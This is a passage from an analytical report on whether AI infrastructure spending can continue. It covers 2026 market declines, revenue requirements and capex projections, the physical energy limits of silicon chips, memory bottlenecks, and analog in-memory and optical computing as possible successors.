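The Nasdaq fell much further on November 5, by 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), described investors as worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another bad day on December 4, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, slightly lower than a month before, according to Xinhua.

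Companies can still raise money after a fall of this size, but it costs them more. A company whose shares have lost 12 percent has to issue about 14 percent more of them to raise the same amount. Firms that depend on bonds and have weak credit ratings are in a worse position. Oracle, for example, is one downgrade away from a junk rating, and many funds can't buy junk bonds. The four largest spenders gave their latest forecasts a week before the November fall, so those forecasts are little guide to how the companies will respond to it.

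### The case that revenue will catch up

One reason to think the spending can continue is that customers are rapidly spending more on AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. The IEA reports that major model providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta says its Muse AI is very expensive to run but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

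S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that companies are investing even more heavily relative to depreciation than they did during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but so far without that era's fragile financing. Companies entered the AI boom with a lot of spare cash. In 2021, those in the S&P 500 index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital equipment, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. The report identifies the main risk as a switch from cash to debt before the returns arrive, and by late 2026 that switch had clearly begun.

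The $740 billion that four companies may spend in 2026 would have to bring in roughly $150 billion a year, after paying for electricity and staff, for as long as the equipment lasts. This assumes that all four divide their spending as Alphabet does. Alphabet says that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking and 35 percent to data centers. With that split, the yearly fractions used earlier average about 0.20.

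The hardware bought in other years adds to this. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $416 billion in 2025 and analysts' forecasts of $777 billion for 2026, $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028. The spending from all four years would have to bring in a total of about $700 billion a year. On the figures above, Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues add up to $72 billion, roughly a tenth of that.

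Tenfold growth between mid-2026 and the end of 2028 means growing about 2.5 times a year, which would be extraordinary for most industries but is half the pace of the past year. The requirement is partly too strict, since much of this hardware serves ordinary cloud customers or helps to sell advertising. But it is too lenient in leaving out the staff and other costs that AI developers have to pay before any revenue reaches the owners of the hardware. Still, $700 billion a year looks attainable if AI can do a substantial share of office work, but not if customers mainly want a better search engine.

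### If the trends continued

The table below extends Epoch AI's two trends to 2030, starting from $750 billion for both spending and operating cash flow in 2026. The GDP figures are based on 华尔街见闻's *科技巨头还能烧多久？*, which estimates that just over $1 trillion of spending in 2027 would be 2.8 percent of American GDP. That implies GDP of about $36 trillion, and the table assumes 5 percent growth a year, including inflation. The last column shows the analysts' forecasts from Vanguard. All amounts are in trillions of dollars.

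| Year | Spending at 70% growth | Share of US GDP | Cash flow at 23% growth | Analysts' spending forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.75 | 2.2% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 2027 | 1.3 | 3.5% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 2.2 | 5.7% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 3.7 | 9.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2030 | 6.3 | 15% | 1.7 | 1.2 |

If their spending keeps growing 70 percent a year, five companies will spend the equivalent of about a seventh of American GDP in 2030, though some of that will go to data centers abroad. They would need about $4.5 trillion from outside investors that year, nearly 18 times what they had raised by June 2026. Their own cash flow might grow faster than before if the investment pays off, but it would have to grow about 70 percent a year to keep up. Spending will therefore almost certainly stop growing this fast before 2030, and probably by 2028.

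Analysts don't expect it to last even that long. They forecast that spending will rise by about 40 percent in 2027 and then level off. If cash flow keeps growing at 23 percent, the companies will be short by about $180 billion in 2027 and $65 billion in 2028, and will have a surplus from 2029, which matches S&P's date for a recovery. They raised more than the shortfall by selling shares and bonds in the first half of 2026, so the plan looks affordable unless the fall in AI shares makes investors much less willing to fund it. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, which starts from Wall Street's forecasts for NVIDIA's sales, total AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16 percent a year.

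Even keeping spending level at $1.2 trillion a year would be hard. Chips wear out or become obsolete, so after a few years most of the money would go to replacing old equipment. The owners would then have to earn at least $1.2 trillion a year, about 3 percent of GDP, after running costs, plus a return for investors. If chips lasted three years instead of six, the same spending would support a much smaller stock of hardware.

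Growth past 2030 needs more than that. Even if the five companies let spending rise only as fast as their cash flow, sustaining 23 percent annual growth would require their cash flow to reach $4.8 trillion by 2035, or 9 percent of GDP. That could happen if AI took over a large part of the work that businesses now pay people to do, or if it made the whole economy grow much faster than 5 percent a year. Otherwise, spending growth has to slow to about the growth rate of the economy, and the computing that companies can add each year will then depend mostly on how much more work each new generation of chips does per dollar.

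## How much more efficient silicon chips can become

Today's chips use hundreds of millions of times more energy per operation than the physical minimum for erasing a bit. Silicon cannot close most of that gap, because practical chips need reliable switches, long wires and a lot of memory.

### The Landauer limit

Imagine a box at temperature T with a single gas molecule inside. If the molecule is in the left half, the box stores a 0, and if it is in the right half, a 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. A piston can do this by moving in from the right until it reaches the middle. In a volume V, one molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve the volume is therefore

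W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The temperature stays the same, so the molecule has no more energy than before, and all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that erased bits for less would violate the second law of thermodynamics. (The limit doesn't apply to a machine that avoids erasing bits, which is the idea behind reversible computing.)

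NVIDIA's H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so each operation uses 0.7 picojoules (pJ), 240 million times the Landauer limit.

### Why the gap is misleading

A floating-point operation involves far more than one bit. Ho and colleagues describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers with 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, or about 300 transistors. Multiplying 16-bit numbers the same way takes about 16 times as many, because each bit of one number has to be multiplied by each bit of the other. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and completes about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or about 148,000 transistors per operation. Many of these transistors serve other purposes, such as control, storage and other number formats.

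Each switch also needs much more energy than kT ln 2 to be reliable. The chance that heat flips a switch with an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit, that chance is one half, so the stored bit is random. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching operations a second. It would still make around 60 errors a second with a barrier of 40 kT, but almost certainly none ever with a barrier of 100 kT.

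*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy et al., 2026) uses 100 kT, about 0.4 attojoules (aJ, a millionth of a picojoule), as the practical minimum for ordinary digital logic. Its simulations of one of the newest silicon transistors give a switching energy of 30 to 50 aJ, about 100 times this minimum and 14,000 times the Landauer limit. ARIA's founding document put the gap to the Landauer limit at only about 1,000 times. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so a chip built for them could go below 100 kT.

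The factor of 240 million is the product of two smaller factors. At 40 aJ per switch, 0.7 pJ is enough energy for 17,500 switches, and each switch uses 14,000 times the Landauer limit. Better transistors can reduce only the 14,000, and reliability accounts for a factor of about 140 within it. The 17,500 includes the energy used by the multiplier itself, the control circuits, the wires and the memory.

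Wires use energy because they store charge. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, according to Ho and colleagues, and the H100 has roughly 240 nanometers of wire per transistor. Charging and discharging that much wire at 0.7 volts takes about 24 aJ, not much less than the transistor itself uses. Shrinking the transistors shortens these wires by bringing the transistors closer together, but it barely changes the capacitance per centimeter, which stayed the same from 2007 to 2022.

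### Why voltage stopped falling

Lowering the voltage further would save a lot of energy, but it would also increase leakage. When a transistor is off, an energy barrier in its channel blocks the current, but a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross it. Lowering the barrier by a voltage ΔV multiplies the number that cross by e^(qΔV/kT), where q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the leakage current grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts (mV) the barrier is lowered.

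This 60 mV figure depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor. Switching off a transistor with a threshold voltage of 300 mV reduces the current by a factor of at most 100,000. If a designer lowers the threshold to 180 mV so the chip can run at a lower supply voltage, the factor falls to 1,000, and the transistor leaks 100 times as much current. Real transistors usually need somewhat more than 60 mV for each tenfold reduction in current.

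Ho and colleagues discuss how low the supply voltage could go:

- In theory, a transistor can still switch at 36 mV. But the current in the on state would be only about four times the current in the off state, and correcting the errors would probably use up the savings.
- Circuit studies find that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that the energy lost to leakage during each operation outweighs the savings on switching.
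- Another analysis puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 provides enough current.

Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering that to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, and 0.2 volts would cut it by a factor of 12. But chips at 0.2 volts run slowly, so a company would need many more of them to do the same work. Since electricity is only about 7 percent of the yearly cost of an AI data center, the company would be reducing a small expense by adding to a larger one. This makes sense only where power is scarce and chips are readily available.

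Leakage is now fairly small. With the leakage of older flat transistors, an idle H100 would waste 520 watts. In the 2010s, chipmakers switched to the FinFET, which has its gate on three sides of a raised channel and can leak thousands of times less. Forecasters in the early 2000s had expected leakage to become the largest use of power by the end of that decade, but it didn't. The FinFET's gate controls the channel better, but it couldn't get below the 60 mV limit, so the voltage stayed the same.

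### An estimate of the ceiling

Ho and colleagues add up the two main uses of energy in an ideal silicon chip. The energy of one operation is

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. They assume each switch has one wire of length L, with capacitance C per unit length and voltage V. The table shows their ranges for the best possible silicon chip and rough values for today, based on their H100 figures and on simulations by Mamaluy and colleagues.

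| Quantity | Today | Range for the ideal chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 30–50 aJ | 0.03–1 aJ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | about 300 | 30–3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per centimeter | 2 pF | 0.2–2 pF |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V |

They draw random values from these ranges many times and calculate the efficiency each time. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules (fJ, a thousandth of a picojoule) per operation. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, it uses 3.4 fJ, which is about 207 times more efficient than the H100. They interpret this as a 50 percent chance that progress will stop before another 207-fold gain. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the likely range is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

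Even the middle of their ranges requires a lot of progress. Capacitance per centimeter has to fall threefold, wires have to become five times shorter, and voltage has to fall to about 0.24 volts. Together, these changes reduce the energy needed to charge a wire by a factor of about 130. The energy of the switch itself has to fall by a factor of more than 200, to about 40 kT. The number of switches can stay about the same.

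The chip industry's own 2022 roadmap projects much smaller gains. It shows no improvement in wire capacitance over 15 years. By 2037, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometers, and the voltage falls only to 0.6 volts. If wire length shrinks in proportion to the spacing, the energy needed to charge a wire falls by a factor of 1.7, not 130.

So 207-fold is best understood as an estimate of what physics permits, whether or not anyone knows how to achieve it. The low end of the range for switching energy, 0.03 aJ, also looks too generous, because it is only about 7 kT and heat would flip roughly one switch in 1,400. (Ho and colleagues give the Landauer limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is negligible in an estimate this uncertain.) Their definition of silicon excludes analog circuits, computing inside memory, optical links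 and reversible logic, so the ceiling doesn't apply to those.

### Why another estimate is thirty times higher

Katti and colleagues write in their 2026 review that silicon is approaching an energy floor of around 100 fJ per operation. They cite Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate is 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 fJ for a 4-bit one.

Much of the confusion comes from differences in numerical precision. Based on NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin GPU running at peak speed uses 71 fJ per 4-bit operation, including its share of the energy used by a data center's other equipment. This is already below the supposed floor. At 16 bits, it uses 625 fJ per operation. Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 5.65 trillion operations per second per watt, or 177 fJ per operation, but their figure is for 8-bit numbers and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The same chip uses 700 fJ for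 an ordinary 16-bit operation.

Energy per operation also depends on what an operation includes. A 16-bit operation takes around 150 fJ in the arithmetic circuits alone. With the voltage and wire lengths in the industry's roadmap, that would fall to roughly 90 to 110 fJ by 2037. If the roadmap is right, 100 fJ is a reasonable floor for 16-bit arithmetic, but it is a projection for the 2030s rather than a physical limit.

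Mamaluy and colleagues count still more energy, estimating that a digital multiply-and-add uses 0.1 to 5 pJ in logic alone and 10 to 100 pJ across a whole GPU or TPU system. On a Rubin GPU running at peak speed, a 16-bit multiply-and-add (two FLOP) takes about 1.25 pJ, including the data center's overheads. Real programs run below peak speed and can use several times more energy per operation, but 10 to 100 pJ looks high for current chips. The successors that Mamaluy and colleagues hope for would use 1 to 100 fJ, and the best digital chips are much closer to the upper end of that range than the researchers' comparison implies.

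### Memory and long wires

None of these ceilings covers memory. Ho and colleagues base their wire lengths on the arithmetic unit and exclude the much longer wires to the memory chips.

Sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 pJ, as much as four 16-bit operations. This is close to the energy stored by charging a centimeter of wire to 0.7 volts, about 0.5 pJ. Smaller transistors don't reduce this energy, because the wire still has to cross the chip. Fetching a 4-bit weight from main memory takes 20 pJ, at 5 pJ per bit.

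Fetching a weight from memory on a Rubin GPU uses as much energy as about 350 4-bit operations. Generating a token takes two operations per weight, so the chip has to use each weight it fetches for about 175 tokens before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency ceiling, that number would rise to almost 50,000 tokens. A chip with arithmetic near that ceiling and today's memory would therefore spend nearly all its energy fetching data, at least when answering requests.

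Memory speed has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Constantin reports that over 20 years peak memory bandwidth grew 30-fold while arithmetic speed grew 90,000-fold. In 2023 Constantin calculated that, if bandwidth kept growing at the same rate, memory would allow only about three times more computing by 2030. That was too pessimistic, since NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU has nearly three times the bandwidth of its predecessor, Blackwell.

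High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made this possible. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes it as a stack of memory chips that combines reasonable capacity with high speed. Each stack connects to the processor through a very large number of short wires. The version in Rubin GPUs has twice as many connections as the previous version.

There is limited room for more memory stacks, because they have to fit around the edge of the processor. If a processor doubles in length and width, its area grows fourfold but its edge only doubles. Memory stacked directly on top of the processor could use the whole area, which is why the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Grand Challenge R&D Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025) calls it a promising route to more than ten times today's bandwidth. But a processor under a stack of memory is harder to cool, and hot memory loses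 its data faster, so it has to refresh the data more often, which produces more heat.

### Using more chips instead

A company that can't get better chips can buy more chips instead, but a training run can use only a limited number. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modeled how a run's work divides among chips.

A matrix multiplication has three dimensions, so its arithmetic is like the volume of a block, and the numbers that go in and out are like the block's faces. If eight times as many chips share the work, each gets a block half as wide in every direction, with an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface. Each operation therefore requires twice as much data movement. With enough chips, the links between them can't move data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

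Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that in a training run limited to three months on 2024 hardware, chips begin to lose a significant share of their time above about 10²⁸ FLOP. The fastest links then on sale would raise this threshold to about 10³⁰. At around 10³¹ FLOP the run becomes impossible, because some steps have to happen in order and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence. Each layer of the model needs the result of the layer before it, and each batch of text needs the parameters that the previous batch produced.

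They expect better links to allow training runs at most 100 times larger. Beyond that, AI developers would have to process more text per step or build models with fewer, wider layers, and both might make training less effective.

Electricity supply would probably stop a company well before it reached the limit at 10³¹ FLOP. At half of a Rubin GPU's peak 16-bit speed, a run of that size would need about 1,600 gigawatts for 90 days, equal to more than 40 percent of the average electric power the world is likely to use in 2030. Even with 4-bit arithmetic, it would need around 180 gigawatts. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need only 1.6 gigawatts at 16 bits, so the slowdown that begins at that size could matter this decade if the largest runs are as big as outsiders think. The slowdown would matter more for a successor chip that is efficient but slow, because a company would need more chips to finish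 in the same time.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Epoch AI finds that AI chips used more than 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production in 2025, and that prices spiked in early 2026. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown about fourfold a year, faster than manufacturers can easily expand production.

SK Hynix, the South Korean company that supplies HBM to NVIDIA, is the world's second-largest memory maker. It has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity through long-term agreements, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage, according to *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026). Industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han,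 2026) say that manufacturers had settled most of their 2027 allocations by August 2026.

SK Hynix's accounts support the claim of a memory shortage, although the company has an interest in telling customers to order early. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80 percent. Profits like that normally attract new capacity, and the company plans to invest at least a third more in 2026 than in 2025. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the industry could end up with too much capacity. Investors seem to share this concern, since SK Hynix shares had fallen by half from their peak by October.

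Each component's share of the cost matters more to developers of new hardware than how long the HBM shortage lasts. HBM rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while the processor stayed near 13 percent (Somala 2026, *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*). A successor that replaced only the processor, however cheap the replacement, would still need expensive, scarce HBM. One that needed much less HBM would have a large advantage during the shortage, even if its arithmetic were no more efficient.

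### Where the recent gains came from

NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) breaks down a thousandfold increase in its chips' inference speed over about ten years. The last column below is a judgment about what further gains could follow.

| Source of the gain | Speedup | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16× | Two more halvings at most |
| Circuits that do more per instruction | 12.5× | Partly |
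| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | Yes, slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | Perhaps once more |

Lower precision was the largest source of efficiency gains. NVIDIA went from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit, and later chips went to 4-bit. Only 2 and 1 bits remain, and models would have to stay accurate with such crude numbers. The savings are also shrinking. A Rubin GPU is 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16, but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. In theory, a multiplier with half as many bits needs a quarter of the circuitry, but halving the bits only halves the data, and other parts of the chip don't shrink at all.

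Specialized circuits save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. An early GPU fetched and decoded an instruction for every multiplication or two, while a newer one does so for a whole block of a matrix. Once fetching and decoding use only a small part of the total energy, there is little left to save this way. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs. Designers could remove some of them, but the chip would then be less useful for anything except the models they had in mind.

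Smaller transistors contributed only a 2.5-fold gain in ten years, about 10 percent a year. The Rubin GPU has about 60 percent more transistors than Blackwell on the same number of large pieces of silicon, so chipmakers can still fit more transistors into the same space. But according to an estimate Constantin cites, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, so buyers have to pay for the extra transistors.

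Packaging is the newest source of improvement. Chipmakers now join several pieces of silicon in one package, and NVIDIA's March 2025 roadmap includes a design with four large pieces that performs 100 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech. Rubin performs 50 quadrillion with two pieces, so the larger package doubles the speed by doubling the silicon, which doesn't reduce the energy per operation. Packaging saves energy only when it shortens the distance that data travels. The industry could probably repeat that saving several times, as long as it can remove the heat.

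### The rate of improvement

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures efficiency at 16-bit precision, so its rate excludes the gains from moving to 8 or 4 bits. At 40 percent a year, efficiency doubles about every two years.

Compared at the same precision, NVIDIA's best chips have improved much more slowly than Epoch AI's rate since 2022. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* lists the power of the GPU alone as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting. At 2 kilowatts, the Rubin uses 0.5 picojoules per 16-bit operation, compared with 0.7 for the H100. That is a 40 percent gain in efficiency over four years, or about 9 percent a year, close to what smaller transistors had contributed before. At 8 bits, the gain is about threefold, or 32 percent a year. The rate exceeds Epoch AI's, at about 58 percent a year, only when the Rubin's 4-bit speed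 is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed, which are each chip's fastest formats for training.

This suggests that much of the recent progress came from lowering precision, which can't go much further. It doesn't show that 16-bit arithmetic has reached its limit. NVIDIA's customers mostly want low precision, so NVIDIA devotes most of the chip to it, and a company designing for 16 bits could do better. Meta's MTIA chip already matched Rubin's 16-bit efficiency in 2024.

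Arithmetic per joule also leaves out some gains. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips improved too. NVIDIA says its Rubin systems produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation. That is a projection for one model serving users who want very fast replies, so the average gain is probably smaller.

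### How many years are left

If efficiency improves by a fraction r each year, a G-fold gain takes ln G / ln(1 + r) years. The table starts from the Rubin GPU's 0.5 pJ per 16-bit operation in 2026.

| Ceiling | Energy per 16-bit operation | Gain left | Years at 40% | Years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katti and colleagues | 100 fJ | 5× | 5 | 17 |
| Ho and colleagues, pessimistic | 17 fJ | 29× | 10 | 35 |
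| Ho and colleagues, central | 3.4 fJ | 147× | 15 | 52 |
| Ho and colleagues, optimistic | 0.7 fJ | 735× | 20 | 69 |
| One bit erasure at the Landauer limit | 0.000003 fJ | 170 million× | 56 | 199 |

At the old rate of improvement, silicon would reach Katti and colleagues' floor around 2031 and Ho and colleagues' central estimate around 2041. The last row is only for comparison, since no 16-bit operation could be done with a single bit erasure.

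The two rates matter as much as the ceilings. At 10 percent a year, silicon wouldn't reach even the lowest ceiling until the 2040s, but AI companies would have trouble long before that, because their chips would be only 2.6 times more efficient after ten years. At 40 percent, they would be 29 times more efficient in the same period. The rate for the next few years will probably be in between, since engineers can still move memory closer to the processor, remove some overhead and perhaps halve the precision once more.

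The US Department of Energy has a more ambitious roadmap, which according to Mamaluy and colleagues calls for chips that are 100 times more efficient in ten years and 1,000 times more efficient in twenty. To meet the twenty-year target, efficiency needs to improve by only about 41 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, but that would take silicon past even the optimistic ceiling in the table. The ten-year target requires 58 percent a year, which NVIDIA has achieved since 2022 only by using fewer bits per number.

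Cheaper chips would help more than more efficient ones wherever money is a tighter limit than energy. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If that continued while spending grew by 5 percent a year, companies could buy about 37 percent more computing each year. Training compute for the largest models has grown more than fourfold a year, so AI developers would face much slower growth, even with silicon chips still well below their efficiency limit.

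## Computing with analog memory and with light

Digital chips keep improving, so a successor has to beat the best digital chip on sale when it arrives, and do so as part of a complete machine. Aifer and colleagues propose two ratios for checking this. The energy ratio is the energy a program uses on the best digital hardware divided by the energy it uses on the new device. The runtime ratio compares running times in the same way. Designers can often improve one ratio by worsening the other, for example by running a chip slowly at a low voltage, so a strict test requires both to be above 1.

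Small demonstrations can be misleading. Aifer and colleagues mention specialized machines that solved an optimization problem with 1,440 variables over 1,000 times faster than ordinary processors. Such prototypes often lose that lead on larger problems because loading the data and reading out the answer take too long. Mamaluy and colleagues want researchers to measure energy at the wall plug, since cooling, power conversion and idle equipment add 10 to 50 percent to the computers' own energy use.

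### Amdahl's law for energy

Amdahl's law limits the energy saved in the same way as it limits the time saved. If a device takes over a share x of the energy use and does that part g times more efficiently, the whole system improves by a factor of

1 / ((1 − x) + x/g)

If a device takes over work that uses a fraction x of a system's energy and does it g times more efficiently, the system's overall gain can't exceed 1/(1 − x), however large g is. Suppose a device is 100 times more efficient at work that uses 80 percent of the energy. That 80 percent shrinks to 0.8 percent and the other 20 percent stays, so the system uses 20.8 percent as much energy as before, a gain of 4.8. A device that used no energy would give a gain of 5. A device that was only 10 times more efficient but covered 90 percent of the energy use would give 5.3, so extending a device to more of the work can save more energy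 than making it more efficient.

The law also applies to the data center as a whole. GPUs use about 40 percent of its power, so replacing them with chips that used none would cut the total by a factor of 1.7, not counting any savings on cooling and power conversion.

### Multiplying inside a memory

An analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or a current (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*). Analog in-memory computing uses the resistor columns described earlier, which multiply voltages by conductances and add up the currents. Here the resistors are memory cells, so the chip does the arithmetic where it stores the weights. A programming circuit first sets each cell's conductance in proportion to one weight. Input circuits then apply a voltage proportional to one input to each row of cells,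 and a converter at the end of each column turns the total current into a digital number.

With conductances of 2, 1 and 3 microsiemens and voltages of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 volts, the wire carries 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1 microamperes. All the columns work at once. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight with cells in two columns and subtract one column's current from the other's.

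In analog memory, the weights never move, which saves the 5 picojoules (pJ) per bit that a digital chip uses to fetch them. But all the weights of a large model have to fit in that memory, and until recently they didn't come close. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a much denser chip from IBM and Micron. It joins a logic chip to 3D flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, which stacks its cells in many tiers. The chip holds about 25 million weights, or 5 million per square millimeter. At that density, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 200 square centimeters of silicon. The densest phase-change chip in the paper's comparison, which stores weights in a material that changes its structure, would need 15,000 square centimeters.

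The density makes the chip somewhat slower, because each of its four memory arrays can compute with only one tier at a time. Using all the weights once takes 48 rounds of 360 nanoseconds each.

For arithmetic alone, the flash chip uses more energy than a GPU. It uses 0.24 pJ per operation, counting only the memory arrays and the circuits that serve them, while a Rubin GPU at full speed uses about 0.06 pJ per 4-bit operation, which is fairly close in precision. But when a GPU generates one token at a time, it has to fetch a weight for every use. Fetching a 4-bit weight takes 20 pJ and supports only two operations, so the GPU uses about 10 pJ per operation, some 40 times as much as the flash chip. If the operator processes more than about 55 tokens together, the GPU uses less energy again. Large AI services batch far more requests than that when they can, so analog memory looks most useful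 for a phone, a robot or a customer who wants very fast replies.

The IBM and Micron chip is an early test vehicle, and Narayanan and colleagues expect to remove much of its supporting circuitry. Some older analog chips use less energy, as little as 0.05 pJ per operation, but fit far fewer weights into each square millimeter. The most efficient chip in their comparison is digital and computes inside ordinary fast memory. It uses 0.016 pJ per operation, not counting the energy for reloading its roughly 128,000 weights.

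### Noise, drift and limited precision

A digital circuit reads both 0.65 and 0.70 volts as 1, but an analog circuit treats them as different numbers, so every small disturbance affects the result. The programming circuit never sets a conductance exactly right, voltage drops along the wires, and heat makes currents fluctuate. Conductances also drift after programming, so a chip that was accurate at first may need recalibrating a few months later.

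Narayanan and colleagues programmed their cells to 16 levels, which would ideally give 4-bit weights. With all errors included, the results were slightly better than exact 3-bit weights would give. On CIFAR-10, an image-recognition test with ten categories, accuracy fell from 96.4 percent in software to 96.0 percent. With 100 categories, it fell from 79.8 to 76.6 percent. Language models may also lose more accuracy, because they choose among many thousands of tokens. Researchers have run at least one small language model, ALBERT, on an analog chip, according to a reference in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026).

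Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise, but slowly. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) measured this on a small optical chip built at Heidelberg. A single reading had an error of 19 percent, and the average of four had an error of 11 percent. With more readings, the error leveled off near 3 percent, mostly because the weights themselves were slightly wrong. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the error, which takes about four times as many readings and four times the energy.

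The industry's move to 4-bit numbers therefore helps analog chips, though it has made digital chips cheaper to run as well.

Training is harder than inference for analog chips. It changes every weight slightly at each step, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this makes it more sensitive to numerical error and drift. Repeated writing also wears out memory cells. If analog chips handle only inference, which takes roughly a third of AI's power, Amdahl's law limits the overall efficiency gain to a factor of 1.5.

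### Multiplying with light

In the simplest optical chips, the brightness of a beam represents an input. The beam passes through a modulator, and the fraction of light the modulator lets through represents the weight. A beam of brightness 0.8 that meets a modulator set to 0.5 comes out at 0.4. Several beams then fall on one photodetector, which produces a current proportional to their total brightness. Other designs multiply through interference between light waves, tiny rings that trap certain colors, or patterned surfaces that scatter the light.

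Light crosses the chip without charging any wires, and a whole matrix multiplication takes one pass. Different colors can also carry separate calculations through the same parts. But light leaks at every junction. At Heidelberg, about 60 percent of the light was lost just from aligning the optical fibers and gluing them to the chip. Many optical parts are also sensitive to temperature, and the American company Lightmatter had to stabilize about a million of them in its processor.

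Three costs remain even if the multiplication itself is nearly free.

An optical processor's inputs and outputs are digital, so converters have to turn each input into light and each result back into bits. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) analyzes an optical design for image recognition and finds that the converters reading the results use the most energy, even though light does most of the computing. According to *LightCode* (2025), conversion and memory traffic can use ten times as much energy as the optical arithmetic.

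Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies nonlinear functions, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Most optical chips compute these functions electronically, which adds a conversion between light and electricity at every layer. MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a small prototype that computes them with light.

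Optical parts are large, so a chip holds few weights. Lightmatter's processor holds 65,536 at a time. To run a model with 100 billion parameters, it would have to replace them all about 1.5 million times per pass, fetching each weight from ordinary memory as a GPU does. The optics save energy only if each fetched weight is used for many tokens, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a modeling study in which the energy benefit appeared chiefly with large models and large batches. Optical chips therefore suit nearly the opposite conditions from analog memory, which has its advantage with small batches.

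### Why larger matrices help

Suppose a chip multiplies n inputs by an n × n matrix. It does n² multiplications and about as many additions, but only n values go in and n come out. If each of those 2n values costs an energy c to convert, drive and read, the energy per operation is

2nc / 2n² = c/n

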